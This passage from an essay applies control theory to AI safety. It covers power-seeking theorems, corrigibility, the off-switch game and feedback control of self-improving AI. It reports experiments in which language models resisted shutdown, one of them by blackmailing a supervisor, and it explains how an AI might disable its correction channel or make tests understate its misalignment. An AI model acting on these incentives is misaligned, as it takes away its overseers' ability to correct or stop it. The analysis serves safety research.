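The argument has a simple core in control terms. Let $\mathcal{R}(x)$ be the *reachable set*, the futures that a controller can bring about from state $x$, and let $J(z)$ be the score it gives to a future $z$. If $\mathcal{R}(y)$ contains everything in $\mathcal{R}(x)$, then

$$\max_{z\in\mathcal{R}(y)} J(z) \;\ge\; \max_{z\in\mathcal{R}(x)} J(z).$$

Enlarging the reachable set can't lower the best attainable value, whatever $J$ is. A heater that can deliver anything from 0 to 3 degrees an hour is at least as useful to its controller as one stuck at 0, because the controller can always choose 0. When outcomes depend on chance, the same is true of the set of reachable probability distributions over futures. Tarsney values an agent's position by the best distribution available from it.

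The invented room shows how much a controller might give up to keep its ability to act. Suppose it is −10 degrees outside, the room is at 20, and the cost each hour is the squared gap to 20 degrees. Heating of 3 degrees an hour holds the room at 20, so the cost is zero. If the owner switches the heater off for three hours, the room falls to 17, then 14.3, then 11.9, at a total cost of about 108. If there is a 10% chance that the owner will do this, the expected cost is about 10.8, and a controller that minimises expected cost would accept up to that much of some other cost to stop the switch from working.

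No real thermostat resists being switched off, because none of its inputs affects the switch and its rule takes no account of the owner. An optimal controller resists shutdown only if one of its inputs can influence the switch, its model predicts that influence, its horizon extends past shutdown, and it has a reason to prefer being on. The inequality allows ties, and it compares only positions where one reachable set contains the other. A running machine can roughly imitate a switched-off one by doing nothing, but it still uses electricity, so a machine whose only aim is to save electricity does best switched off.

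### How many goals favour staying on?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made "a wide range of goals" precise by counting reward functions. In a small example, shutdown leads to one final state and continuing leads to a choice of three. The agent stays in its final state forever and cares only about the reward there. If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so continuing is optimal with probability 3/4. If continuing offers a choice of $n$ final states, the probability is $n/(n+1)$.

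The theorem doesn't require random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest number in six of them, and continuing is optimal in the other 18. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

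They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V^*_R$ is the best attainable total of discounted rewards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the reward for its current state, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose any of three final states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

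The results hold for environments with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent, and they depend on symmetry:

- For any discount factor, the options after continuing must contain a copy of the options after shutdown. This means that swapping some states for others turns every course of action on the shutdown side into one on the continuing side. The agent must also have no other route to the states on either side.
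- For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, only the places where it can end up matter. The final states or cycles on one side must contain a copy of those on the other, and must not overlap with the remaining ones.

It follows that if an agent can choose between at least three states to stay in forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal on average to end up in a different one. This applies to a given spot in the middle of a room as much as to shutdown. But a robot can pass through that spot and move on, whereas it can't leave a shutdown state, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

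The number 3/4 depends on how the environment is described. Merging the three continuing states into one lowers the probability to 1/2, and splitting them into 99 raises it to 99%. The number also depends on the states' rewards being independent. If the three states always have equal rewards, because the agent cares only about something they share, the probability is again 1/2. Turner and colleagues also show that moving to the state with the most power isn't always the best choice. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

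### From optimal policies to trained agents

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with *retargetability*. A decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, is retargetable from death to survival if each setting that leads to death has $n$ rearrangements that lead to survival, and different settings share none of these rearrangements. At least $n$ times as many settings then lead to survival as to death.

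Even a simple procedure can be retargetable. One that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 qualifies, and it survives on the other five settings, whereas one that ignores the number and always chooses death is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable because they can produce agents for more kinds of task. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so no choice of reward could direct it to anything outside.

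Developers don't pick rewards at random, however, and training shapes what an agent learns. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training, and assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training, and can either shut down or go on to states it can revisit. If $n$ of these states are worth revisiting, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown.

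The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once but receives the other reward at every visit. If the first visit comes at step 10 and the others every ten steps after that, the visits together are worth about 0.6 times a single immediate reward with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 1.6 times with a factor of 0.95. The result therefore holds only if the agent gives enough weight to the future. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, so a goal can't penalize continued operation.

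The weakest assumption is that the chances are equal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one, because training teaches general features such as theft that carry over to new cases. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumption among those they would like others to relax, and give an example where the wrong feature carried over. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with the coin at the far end learned to run to the end, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. These examples suggest that what an agent learns about shutdown depends on which features training has taught it, which we can't determine by counting goals.

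Maier and colleagues reach the same conclusion as the theorems by a different argument. They argue that optimization pressure favours any behaviour that keeps more high-scoring trajectories available. Oversight removes some of these trajectories, so optimization favours resisting it. But training can reward resistance directly only if orders to stop occur during training and ignoring them earns a higher score. Maier and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably build in the opposite pressure.

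### What do the theorems show about real agents?

Several philosophers accept the mathematics but dispute what follows from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies ordinary decision theory to an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds that it is biased towards preserving its desires, towards actions that leave less to chance, and towards actions that allow more choices later. These biases can conflict, because an action that allows many later choices is often less predictable. Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

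Bostrom also moves from the claim that something would help an agent reach its goal to the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad suggests treating the two claims separately. Robbing a bank would help most people pay for most of what they want, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. In his paper on shutdown, Thorstad argues that an agent may have many goals, that some of these may conflict with its survival, and that a catastrophe for humanity would defeat many of them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he concludes that no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the argument that AI systems would disempower humanity. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what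 it means to promote a goal.

Tarsney's reply partly vindicates Bostrom. He proves that several forms of power are convergent instrumental goals for expected-utility maximisers, without assuming that they maximise a discounted sum of rewards. He also proves that not every pair of options can be ranked by power. For example, a boat and a workshop offer different futures, and we can't say which offers more power without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In control terms, such power comes close to making the world controllable, because the agent's reachable set then contains nearly everything it could reach from any other position.

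If resisting correction would lower an optimal controller's total cost, the controller will resist, because its cost function already includes everything it weighs. The dispute is then about what a real system's cost function would contain, if it has one. The theorems treat an ordinary goal as one arrangement of rewards among many, whereas developers work hard to get particular ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

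### Why an AI might disable its own feedback

Developers could try to avoid a fixed goal by having the AI estimate what people want, update that estimate from their feedback, and always act on the latest version. This looks like closed-loop control, but it is flawed if the AI uses its current estimate to score the whole future.

Suppose an AI runs the heating and estimates that the household wants 22 degrees. It predicts that tomorrow the family will correct this to 19, and that it will then hold the room at 19. Under today's estimate, each hour at 19 adds a penalty of $3^2 = 9$, or 216 for a day. The AI could avoid this penalty by disconnecting the panel that the family uses for corrections. If it minimizes the penalty under its current estimate, it will treat the coming correction as a disturbance to prevent. If the family made the correction anyway, the AI would have the same reason to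 prevent the next change from 19.

The incentive to resist correction disappears if the AI scores only the next hour, but the AI then loses most of its ability to plan. The incentive also disappears if the AI treats its estimate as evidence of the temperature the family really wants. It then tries to minimize the gap between the room's temperature and that one, and it expects a correction to reduce this gap.

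Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent can allow a correction without being irrational. But a system built to carry out the calculation above still has an incentive to resist correction, even if rationality doesn't require it to resist.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

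In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a related problem in learning. If an operator often interrupts a robot in one place, the robot collects less reward there and may learn to stay away. Orseau and Armstrong call a learning method *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best without them.

Two standard methods differ in this respect. Both estimate the value $Q$ of taking an action in a state, using the reward $r$ and what comes next:

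$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(x',a').$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best next action $a'$, while Sarsa uses the value of the next action the robot actually took. Suppose a robot works two rounds, either outdoors for 10 per round or indoors for 8, and the discount factor is 0.9. Half the time, an operator calls it in after one round outdoors, so it earns nothing in the second. Sarsa values going outdoors at $10 + 0.9 \times 5 = 14.5$ and staying in at $8 + 0.9 \times 8 = 15.2$, so the robot learns to stay in. Q-learning values going outdoors at $10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$, with or without the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the robot still explores enough, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

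This removes a bias from learning, but it doesn't make a robot help with interruptions or keep the switch working. The interruptions also have to be temporary, since a robot that is permanently shut down stops learning. An agent that plans with a model containing the switch can still conclude that blocking it would help achieve its objective.

### Uncertainty and the off switch

The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, gives an AI a positive reason to leave the switch alone. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Let $U$ be the value of its plan to the person, with zero as the value of doing nothing. The person knows $U$ and the AI doesn't. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth

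$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

so it is never worse than acting or switching off. The off switch has become a source of information about the AI's own objective.

For example, an investment assistant estimates that a trade has a 70% chance of earning its client €4,000 and a 30% chance of losing €6,000. Trading immediately would earn €1,000 on average. If the client knows whether the trade will make money, waiting for the client's decision would earn €2,800 on average, because the client would block a losing trade.

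The advantage shrinks if the client makes mistakes. In this example, the assistant does better to trade without asking if the client is wrong more than 39% of the time. If the assistant is 90% sure that the trade is good, the limit falls to 14%, and at 98% it falls to 3%. If the assistant is certain, asking gains nothing even when the client is infallible, and it does harm when the client can err. An AI that learns quickly therefore loses its reason to defer, which is safe only if its confidence is justified. That confidence may be unjustified if the designers make an error in the set of objectives the AI considers possible, and Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that the AI can then lose the incentive to follow a shutdown command. Sven Neth objected in 2025 that an AI might also not value learning, or might not expect to learn what people really prefer.

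### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a broader goal in 2015, which they called *corrigibility*. According to Thorstad's list of their conditions, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

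Soares and colleagues examined the idea of rewarding an agent for being shut down. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to an agent and shutdown is worth 0. The agent would give up anything less than 10 to block its shutdown button. With a reward of 12 for shutdown, it would try to get someone to press the button. A reward of exactly 10 makes it indifferent, but an indifferent agent won't give up even 0.01 to repair a broken button. It also has no reason to put a button in any system it builds to help with its work. The reward must change whenever the value of the remaining work changes. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions.

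Elliott Thornley generalised the difficulty in 2024. In his model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. He makes several standard assumptions about rational choice, and also assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. He proves that the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown, and will reliably cause the button to be pressed if it prefers shutdown.

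Thorstad answers with the example of a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it ignored one. This removes the conflict for an agent that believes the request and cares about the people who make it, but corrigibility was meant to keep a switch working when developers have failed to produce such an agent. To cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, an agent would have to care very little about human wishes. Thorstad thinks this is a much stronger assumption than imperfect alignment, and that nobody has yet defended it adequately.

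Thornley's theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in small grid worlds to collect as many coins as possible given the length of their run, and to make every available length equally likely. The agents came close to the best possible score on both aims. Thorstad objects that this training reduces performance. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent prolongs the run and collects 100. The loss is at most half with two possible lengths, but it can be nine-tenths with ten. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

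### What happens when people try to shut models down?

In 2025, researchers began to test some of these predictions in experiments on language models. In one experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can act against a shutdown when it has leverage, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

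Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a more systematic test, which Thorstad calls the most comprehensive so far. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

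The models' resistance to shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over every other instruction.

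Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance to shutdown can arise in some leading models and be hard to eliminate. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind think unclear instructions may explain it. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more in that case.

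Thorstad adds that the experiment tested only one kind of task, with no significant harm at stake, and that most of the resistance remaining after clear instructions came from one model. He therefore considers it weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. That is fair, but the experiment also bears on the original argument, which never required a drive to survive. A model that keeps working because it gives the task more weight than the shutdown behaves much like the robot sent for coffee. The follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggests that clear instructions can change this weighting in present models. Even if the rate of resistance were only 2%, about 20 of every 1,000 running copies would keep working after an order to stop.

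## Can people keep a changing AI system on course by feedback?

Shutting a model down is the bluntest way to correct it. Developers more often retrain it, change its instructions or replace it with a successor, and then test whether it behaves better. In control theory's terms, the AI is the plant, and the people who measure and adjust it are the controller. Wiener saw that a wrong starting point matters less if corrections arrive in time.

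### A destination nobody knows in advance

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares alignment to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles with no sensors. A programmer who could predict the weather, road friction and every other car's movements could plan every turn beforehand, but in practice small errors in any such open-loop plan would build up until the car crashed. Shah also cites theorems that let engineers guarantee, for many motion tasks, that a feedback controller will reach its goal safely even if an adversary pushes the vehicle, provided the pushes have a known limit. If the vehicle follows a fixed plan instead, the adversary can usually find a push that makes the plan fail.

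One approach to alignment resembles the car without sensors. An AI would learn, just once, a utility function that specifies what is best in every future situation. The function would have to be right about technologies nobody has imagined, and about how people's preferences change in response to them. In Shah's analogy, these changes are the disturbances, and fresh information about what people want is the feedback. He claims that any plan for aligning a long-running AI needs some way of finding out what people want in radically different circumstances, though not that someone must steer the AI every few seconds. This applies even to proposals in which the AI consults simulated people, who would need experiences like those of real people to give good feedback.

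Shah also says the analogy partly fails because the driver knows that the destination is Los Angeles, whereas nobody knows exactly what people want from AI, not even the people themselves. They can't always tell when the system is off course, so someone also has to look after the process by which they work out what they want. Otherwise an AI could reduce the measured error to zero by persuading them to change the set-point.

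People may also be unable to judge what a very capable AI proposes. Shah is fairly optimistic about this. He argues that by the time the questions are that hard, the AI has probably already learned the simple parts of what people want, which should be enough to avoid a catastrophe. AI tools could also help people understand the harder questions. But a question can be hard because of the facts, even when people know what they want. For example, a reviewer who would hate for a program to contain a hidden back door may still approve one that does because they can't detect it.

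### Steering through self-improvement

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a similar case about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems repeatedly develop more capable AI systems. He imagines a world where engineers have never heard of feedback. They try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and leaving it alone. Turbulence and uneven thrust shift the angle slightly, and the rocket misses by millions of kilometres. Physicists in this world correctly argue that no launch could be accurate enough, and conclude that nobody can travel to Mars. Real spacecraft get there by measuring and correcting their course.

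Millidge thinks much of alignment theory makes the same mistake. It assumes that developers have to load exactly the right values into an AI before self-improvement begins, and then hope that the values survive. He agrees that this would be hopeless. He proposes instead to start with a model that is reasonably well aligned and accepts correction, and to keep bringing it back as it changes. This requires the usual parts of a control loop:

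| Part | What developers could use | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Behavioural tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, inspection of the network's internals | Cover most of the independent ways in which values could shift, and run faster than the rounds |
| Actuators | Retraining, editing the model, steering its internal activity | Cover the same range, and push in the intended direction |
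| Target | A region of aligned behaviour | Come with a measure of deviation that a computer can calculate |
| Timing | A pause after each round | Let tests and corrections finish before the next round |

Actuators only have to move the system in the intended direction, and nobody needs to know exactly how far. Timing may be easier than in spaceflight, because developers can pause an AI for as long as their tests take, provided it doesn't resist. Millidge also expects rounds of feedback that involve retraining large models to last weeks or months, which is slow enough for people to take part.

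The sensors are harder. Millidge says that observability is in theory almost total, since developers have the model's code, its parameters and a record of its internal activity, but that using all this will probably take big advances in interpretability. In control terms, developers can already read most of the state, but they lack a way to calculate from those billions of numbers how far the system is from its target.

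Millidge is also optimistic that rough models can be good enough. He argues that simple controllers often handle complicated plants because a system that feedback keeps near its target behaves almost linearly, which makes it easy to control. This requires the AI to start close enough to the target and to change in small enough steps. Even linearity does not guarantee stability, since the plant in Doyle's example was perfectly linear and an actuator a few per cent stronger than expected could still destabilise the system. One reader of Millidge's essay objected that rocket engineers can plot a realistic course to Mars because they know the physics of spaceflight, whereas nobody knows the corresponding "physics" of self-improvement. On this view, control theory is at best a framework, and the hard work of understanding self-improvement remains to be done.

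### How delay turns corrections into errors

A small model shows what such a loop can and can't do. Its numbers are invented. Let $e_n$ be how much too permissive an AI system is after $n$ rounds of self-improvement. Zero is the target, and a negative value means that the system is too timid. Left alone, each round makes the deviation 20% larger. The developers subtract half of the deviation they measured, but the measurement is $d$ rounds old:

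$$e_{n+1} = 1.2\,e_n - 0.5\,e_{n-d}.$$

The table shows what follows if a deviation of 10 appears in a system that was previously on target.

| Correction | What happens to the deviation | Long-run change in its size per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches 62 after ten rounds | 20% growth |
| No delay | Falls to 7, 4.9, 3.4 and so on | 30% decline |
| One round late | Rises to 12, swings to −1.6, then almost vanishes | 29% decline |
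| Two rounds late | Rises to 14.4, swings to −11, then to 8.6 | 3.5% decline |
| Three rounds late | Rises to 17.3, swings to −28, then to 47 | 6% growth |

The top row supports Millidge's main point. Without feedback, if the system starts a hundred times closer to the target, the deviation reaches the same size only about 25 rounds later. Prompt feedback removes the deviation whatever its initial size.

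With a delay of three rounds, feedback fails even though every measurement is accurate and every correction is in the right direction for the deviation it responds to. By round 7 the deviation is down to 1.3, and the developers should correct almost nothing. But their latest measurement is the 15.7 from round 4, so they subtract 7.9 and the system ends up at −6.3. It is now too timid, and they keep making it more timid for several rounds.

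If the developers subtract 0.3 of the measured deviation instead of 0.5, feedback still works with a delay of three rounds, and the swings shrink by about 4% a round. Subtracting 0.2 or less is too little, because it at best matches the growth. The range of workable values narrows as the delay increases, and no value works at a delay of five rounds or more. The developers would then need to predict the present deviation from the old measurement and the corrections they have made since. That takes an accurate model of how the AI changes, which Millidge hoped to do without. Any error in the old measurement would also grow by a factor of about 2.5 over five rounds.

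In this model, the danger depends on how many rounds the delay lasts, so a test that takes a fixed amount of time becomes more dangerous as rounds get shorter. Suppose testing and the first round each take six weeks, and each later round is a tenth shorter than the one before. After 11 rounds, the test spans more than three rounds at their new length, and after 16 rounds, which take less than a year in total, it spans more than five. Pausing after each round removes the problem, but the pauses take up a growing share of the schedule and slow progress more.

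Whether the rounds speed up like this depends on how strongly self-improvement feeds itself. If each improvement makes possible another one $r$ times as large, a first improvement of size 1 leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

when $r$ is below 1. The total is 2 at $r = 0.5$ and 10 at $r = 0.9$, and from $r = 1$ upwards it has no limit. A self-improving AI therefore involves two loops, one that amplifies its capabilities and one in which people try to correct it. The correcting loop has to stay fast compared with the amplifying one.

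### When the measurements are wrong

Another reader objected that a controller is only as good as its measurements, and that developers have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to measure how far a model is from it. If they could measure that distance, the reader argued, they wouldn't need control theory, because they could adjust the model's parameters directly by following a gradient, the direction that reduces the distance fastest.

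The last part of the objection is mistaken. Following a gradient is itself a form of feedback, since it means measuring an error, making a correction and measuring again. The example with a three-round delay also shows that perfect measurements don't guarantee success. But the reader is right that feedback can't remove an error in the measurements. If the test always reads low by $b$ and there is no delay, the model becomes

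$$e_{n+1} = 1.2\,e_n - 0.5\,(e_n - b) = 0.7\,e_n + 0.5\,b,$$

and the deviation settles at $0.5b/0.3$, or about $1.67b$. It settles above $b$ because the system keeps drifting and the developers correct only part of what they see. A stronger correction brings it closer to $b$. Integral action, which removed the steady gap in the heated room, would bring it to exactly $b$ and no further, since it works on the reading and not on the true deviation. The loop would be stable, the test would report no problem, and the system would still be too permissive.

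Bad measurement does less harm if the test misses a constant share of every deviation. If the test reveals only half, the developers subtract a quarter of the deviation each round, and it still shrinks by 5% a round. The loop works as long as the test reveals more than 40%. The danger is much greater if the test misses some kind of deviation altogether, because that kind grows by 20% a round however carefully the developers correct the others.

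Tests may also reveal less as models improve, for instance because a more capable model can better tell when it is being tested. Suppose a test reveals the whole deviation at first, then a tenth less each round than the round before. A deviation of 10 falls to 2.4 by round 9 and then starts to rise. By round 17 it has reached 3.9, but the measured deviation has fallen by about 30% since round 9, so the developers would have had good reason to think things were improving during those eight rounds. Around round 24 the actual deviation is back to 10.

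Goodhart's law can have the same effect when developers retrain a model to score better on a test. They can hold some tests out of training and use them only as checks. But if they keep changing the model until it passes those tests, the tests also become part of the objective.

A third reader, who disagreed with the pessimists, still thought Millidge had misunderstood them. According to this reader, they expect the first capable AI to have the wrong goals already, rather than small deviations that grow a little each round, and to accept correction only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting. The equation treats the AI as passive, like a room that cools down. But an AI with an incentive to disable its feedback could make the test understate its deviation or make the correction ineffective, and it would have the most reason to do so when its deviation was largest.

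Someone else pointed out that control theory tends to assume smooth changes, while self-improvement happens in finite steps. A model that crosses a capability threshold might behave quite differently from its predecessor. The developers' measurements of how earlier versions responded to corrections would then be little help in predicting how the new model will respond to the next one.

### Does the overseer have to match the AI?

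Many people doubt that a less capable overseer could control a more capable system at all. Ross Ashby, who later helped to prove the good regulator theorem, stated a relevant limit in 1956. His *law of requisite variety* concerns a regulator that sees a disturbance $D$ and chooses a response $R$, which together determine an outcome $Z$. "Variety" is the number of distinct possibilities, or its logarithm in bits. Ashby assumed that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With entropy as the measure of variety, it follows that

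$$H(Z) \;\ge\; H(Z \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D) - H(R).$$

The first step holds because learning the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average. The second holds because, once the response is known, the outcome reveals which disturbance occurred, so the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The last holds because learning the response can remove at most $H(R)$ bits of uncertainty about the disturbance. Ashby summarized the result as "only variety can destroy variety".

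Suppose an AI system can fail in 1,024 equally likely ways and its overseers have 32 different remedies. The failures have 10 bits of variety and the remedies at most 5, so at least 5 bits, or 32 different outcomes, remain. Better tests can matter more than additional remedies. If the tests only sort the failures into eight groups, the overseers can't sensibly use more than eight remedies, or 3 bits, and at least 128 outcomes remain.

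The law concerns the number of distinct responses an overseer has, not its intelligence, so it is less discouraging for a weaker overseer than it looks. It also assumes that no single response deals with several disturbances. A thermostat can handle open windows, cold nights and crowds of visitors with one rule because they all affect the temperature, which is the only thing it has to control. Millidge makes a similar point with hunger and thirst, simple signals that control the behaviour of complicated animals fairly well. An off switch is a more extreme case because, if it works, it turns all 1,024 failures into the same outcome, a system that does nothing.

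A weak overseer can therefore meet Ashby's condition if the target is coarse enough. Keeping an AI from doing anything drastic needs far fewer responses than getting it to do a complicated job exactly as people want, but an overseer who switches it off whenever in doubt will get little work from it. Overseers can also increase their variety by working together. Ashby thought the limit for a well-organised team of $n$ people might be about $n$ times that for one person. Developers can add AI assistants to the team, but then they have to oversee the assistants too.

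Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee control, since an overseer with enough remedies may still choose the wrong ones. The entropies also describe disturbances that occur with fixed probabilities, but an AI trying to escape correction would pick the failures its overseers handle worst.

### What being in control requires

*Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* complains that AI safety researchers have narrowed the word "control" to mean the ability to make an AI pursue certain goals, and have left out the sensors, actuators and physical dynamics that an engineer would ask about. Millidge's proposal largely avoids this criticism. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, raise a different problem, which is that people often discuss losing control without saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals,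 whose achievement isn't a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it happens. They list four requirements:

- whoever is in control can keep setting goals, and can replace those that fail or stop being useful;
- they have a working control loop that senses, decides and intervenes;
- the loop has requisite variety, enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it;
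- the goals of any subsystems are sufficiently aligned with the goals above them.

The ability to replace goals partly answers Shah's worry about the unknown destination, because this definition requires people to remain able to change their minds, even if they don't know where they will end up. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who finds the road to the airport blocked. The tourist can give up a small goal to keep a larger one by taking another route, booking a later flight or cancelling the trip. Someone who insists on the original route may lose the whole holiday.

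Any part of a control loop can fail. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the unreliable readings led to the crash. In 2018 an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. Chin and colleagues also describe slower failures. In the early 2000s, ambulance crews who followed their protocols for severe limb bleeding could give worse care than the best available, because the protocols lagged behind what medics had learned about tourniquets in Afghanistan and Iraq. A bus company that cuts routes using data from its timetable app will consistently undercount elderly passengers. As with the test that always reads low, collecting more of the same data won't help.

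In discussing Ashby's law of requisite variety, Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. Only the responses that people actually use count under the law. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard is no use in one if someone has set it never to run at full power. Likewise, the ability to withdraw a dangerous model is no use if the developer would never accept the commercial loss.

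The last two requirements can conflict. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion can cope better with closed roads, but the drivers also have more opportunities to pursue their own aims. Developers face the same trade-off when they give an AI agent more tools, because the agent can then handle more surprises but also has more ways to go wrong. Rules that keep it from going wrong also limit what it can do.

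Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence and journals flooded with fake papers, where the variety of the environment has grown beyond what the institutions can handle. AI can also reduce people's own variety, for example when workers lose skills because they rely on it.

Chin and colleagues' framework leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so two observers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether anyone has lost control. They also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem for the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Their list works better for finding where a particular arrangement might fail than for predicting how likely it is to fail.

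### Is lasting control impossible?

Some writers think no feedback arrangement could work for long. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing heavily in it, and says nobody has published a rigorous argument that the problem of controlling AI is solvable.

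Yampolskiy illustrates one of his arguments with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy concludes that no option provides both control and safety, because people who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, and delegating control means losing it.

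This treats control as all or nothing, but a passenger can let a self-driving car choose the route and still overrule it when it heads for the gym. Chin and colleagues make the same point with a shepherd, who controls the flock through a dog without directing each sheep. Such an arrangement carries some risk, since the passenger may overrule the car wrongly, but so does a car with a sensible driver.

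Yampolskiy would reply that perfection is the right standard here, because partial safety isn't enough when a mistake could end humanity. But a proof that some risk remains doesn't show how large it is. He also concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, arguing that a solution for it would cover the easier ones. Even if control is impossible in that case, it may be possible in easier ones, and he accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. Paul Christiano, one of the opponents he quotes, says that failure to solve a problem so far is not strong evidence that it is insoluble. Yudkowsky adds that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

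Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of his mentor Forrest Landry, presents a more specific argument in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*. It concerns AI that can maintain and replace its own parts without people. The argument runs as follows:

- Such an AI can stay aligned only through a control loop that senses its effects on the world, models them, compares them with its values and corrects them.
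- Each step misses something. The AI's signals are a tiny fraction of everything that happens physically, and what one step misses adds to what the next one misses.
- Detection and correction take time, and in the meantime a small side effect can grow. The AI can't avoid this by pausing all its internal code for inspection, because the inspector is part of that code.
- Some side effects happen to help the components that cause them to survive or multiply, so those components become more common. Ellen calls this *substrate-needs convergence*. No part of the AI has to want it.
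- Machines thrive in conditions that would kill people, such as a much wider range of temperatures. As the uncorrected effects build up, the environment moves outside the range in which people can live.

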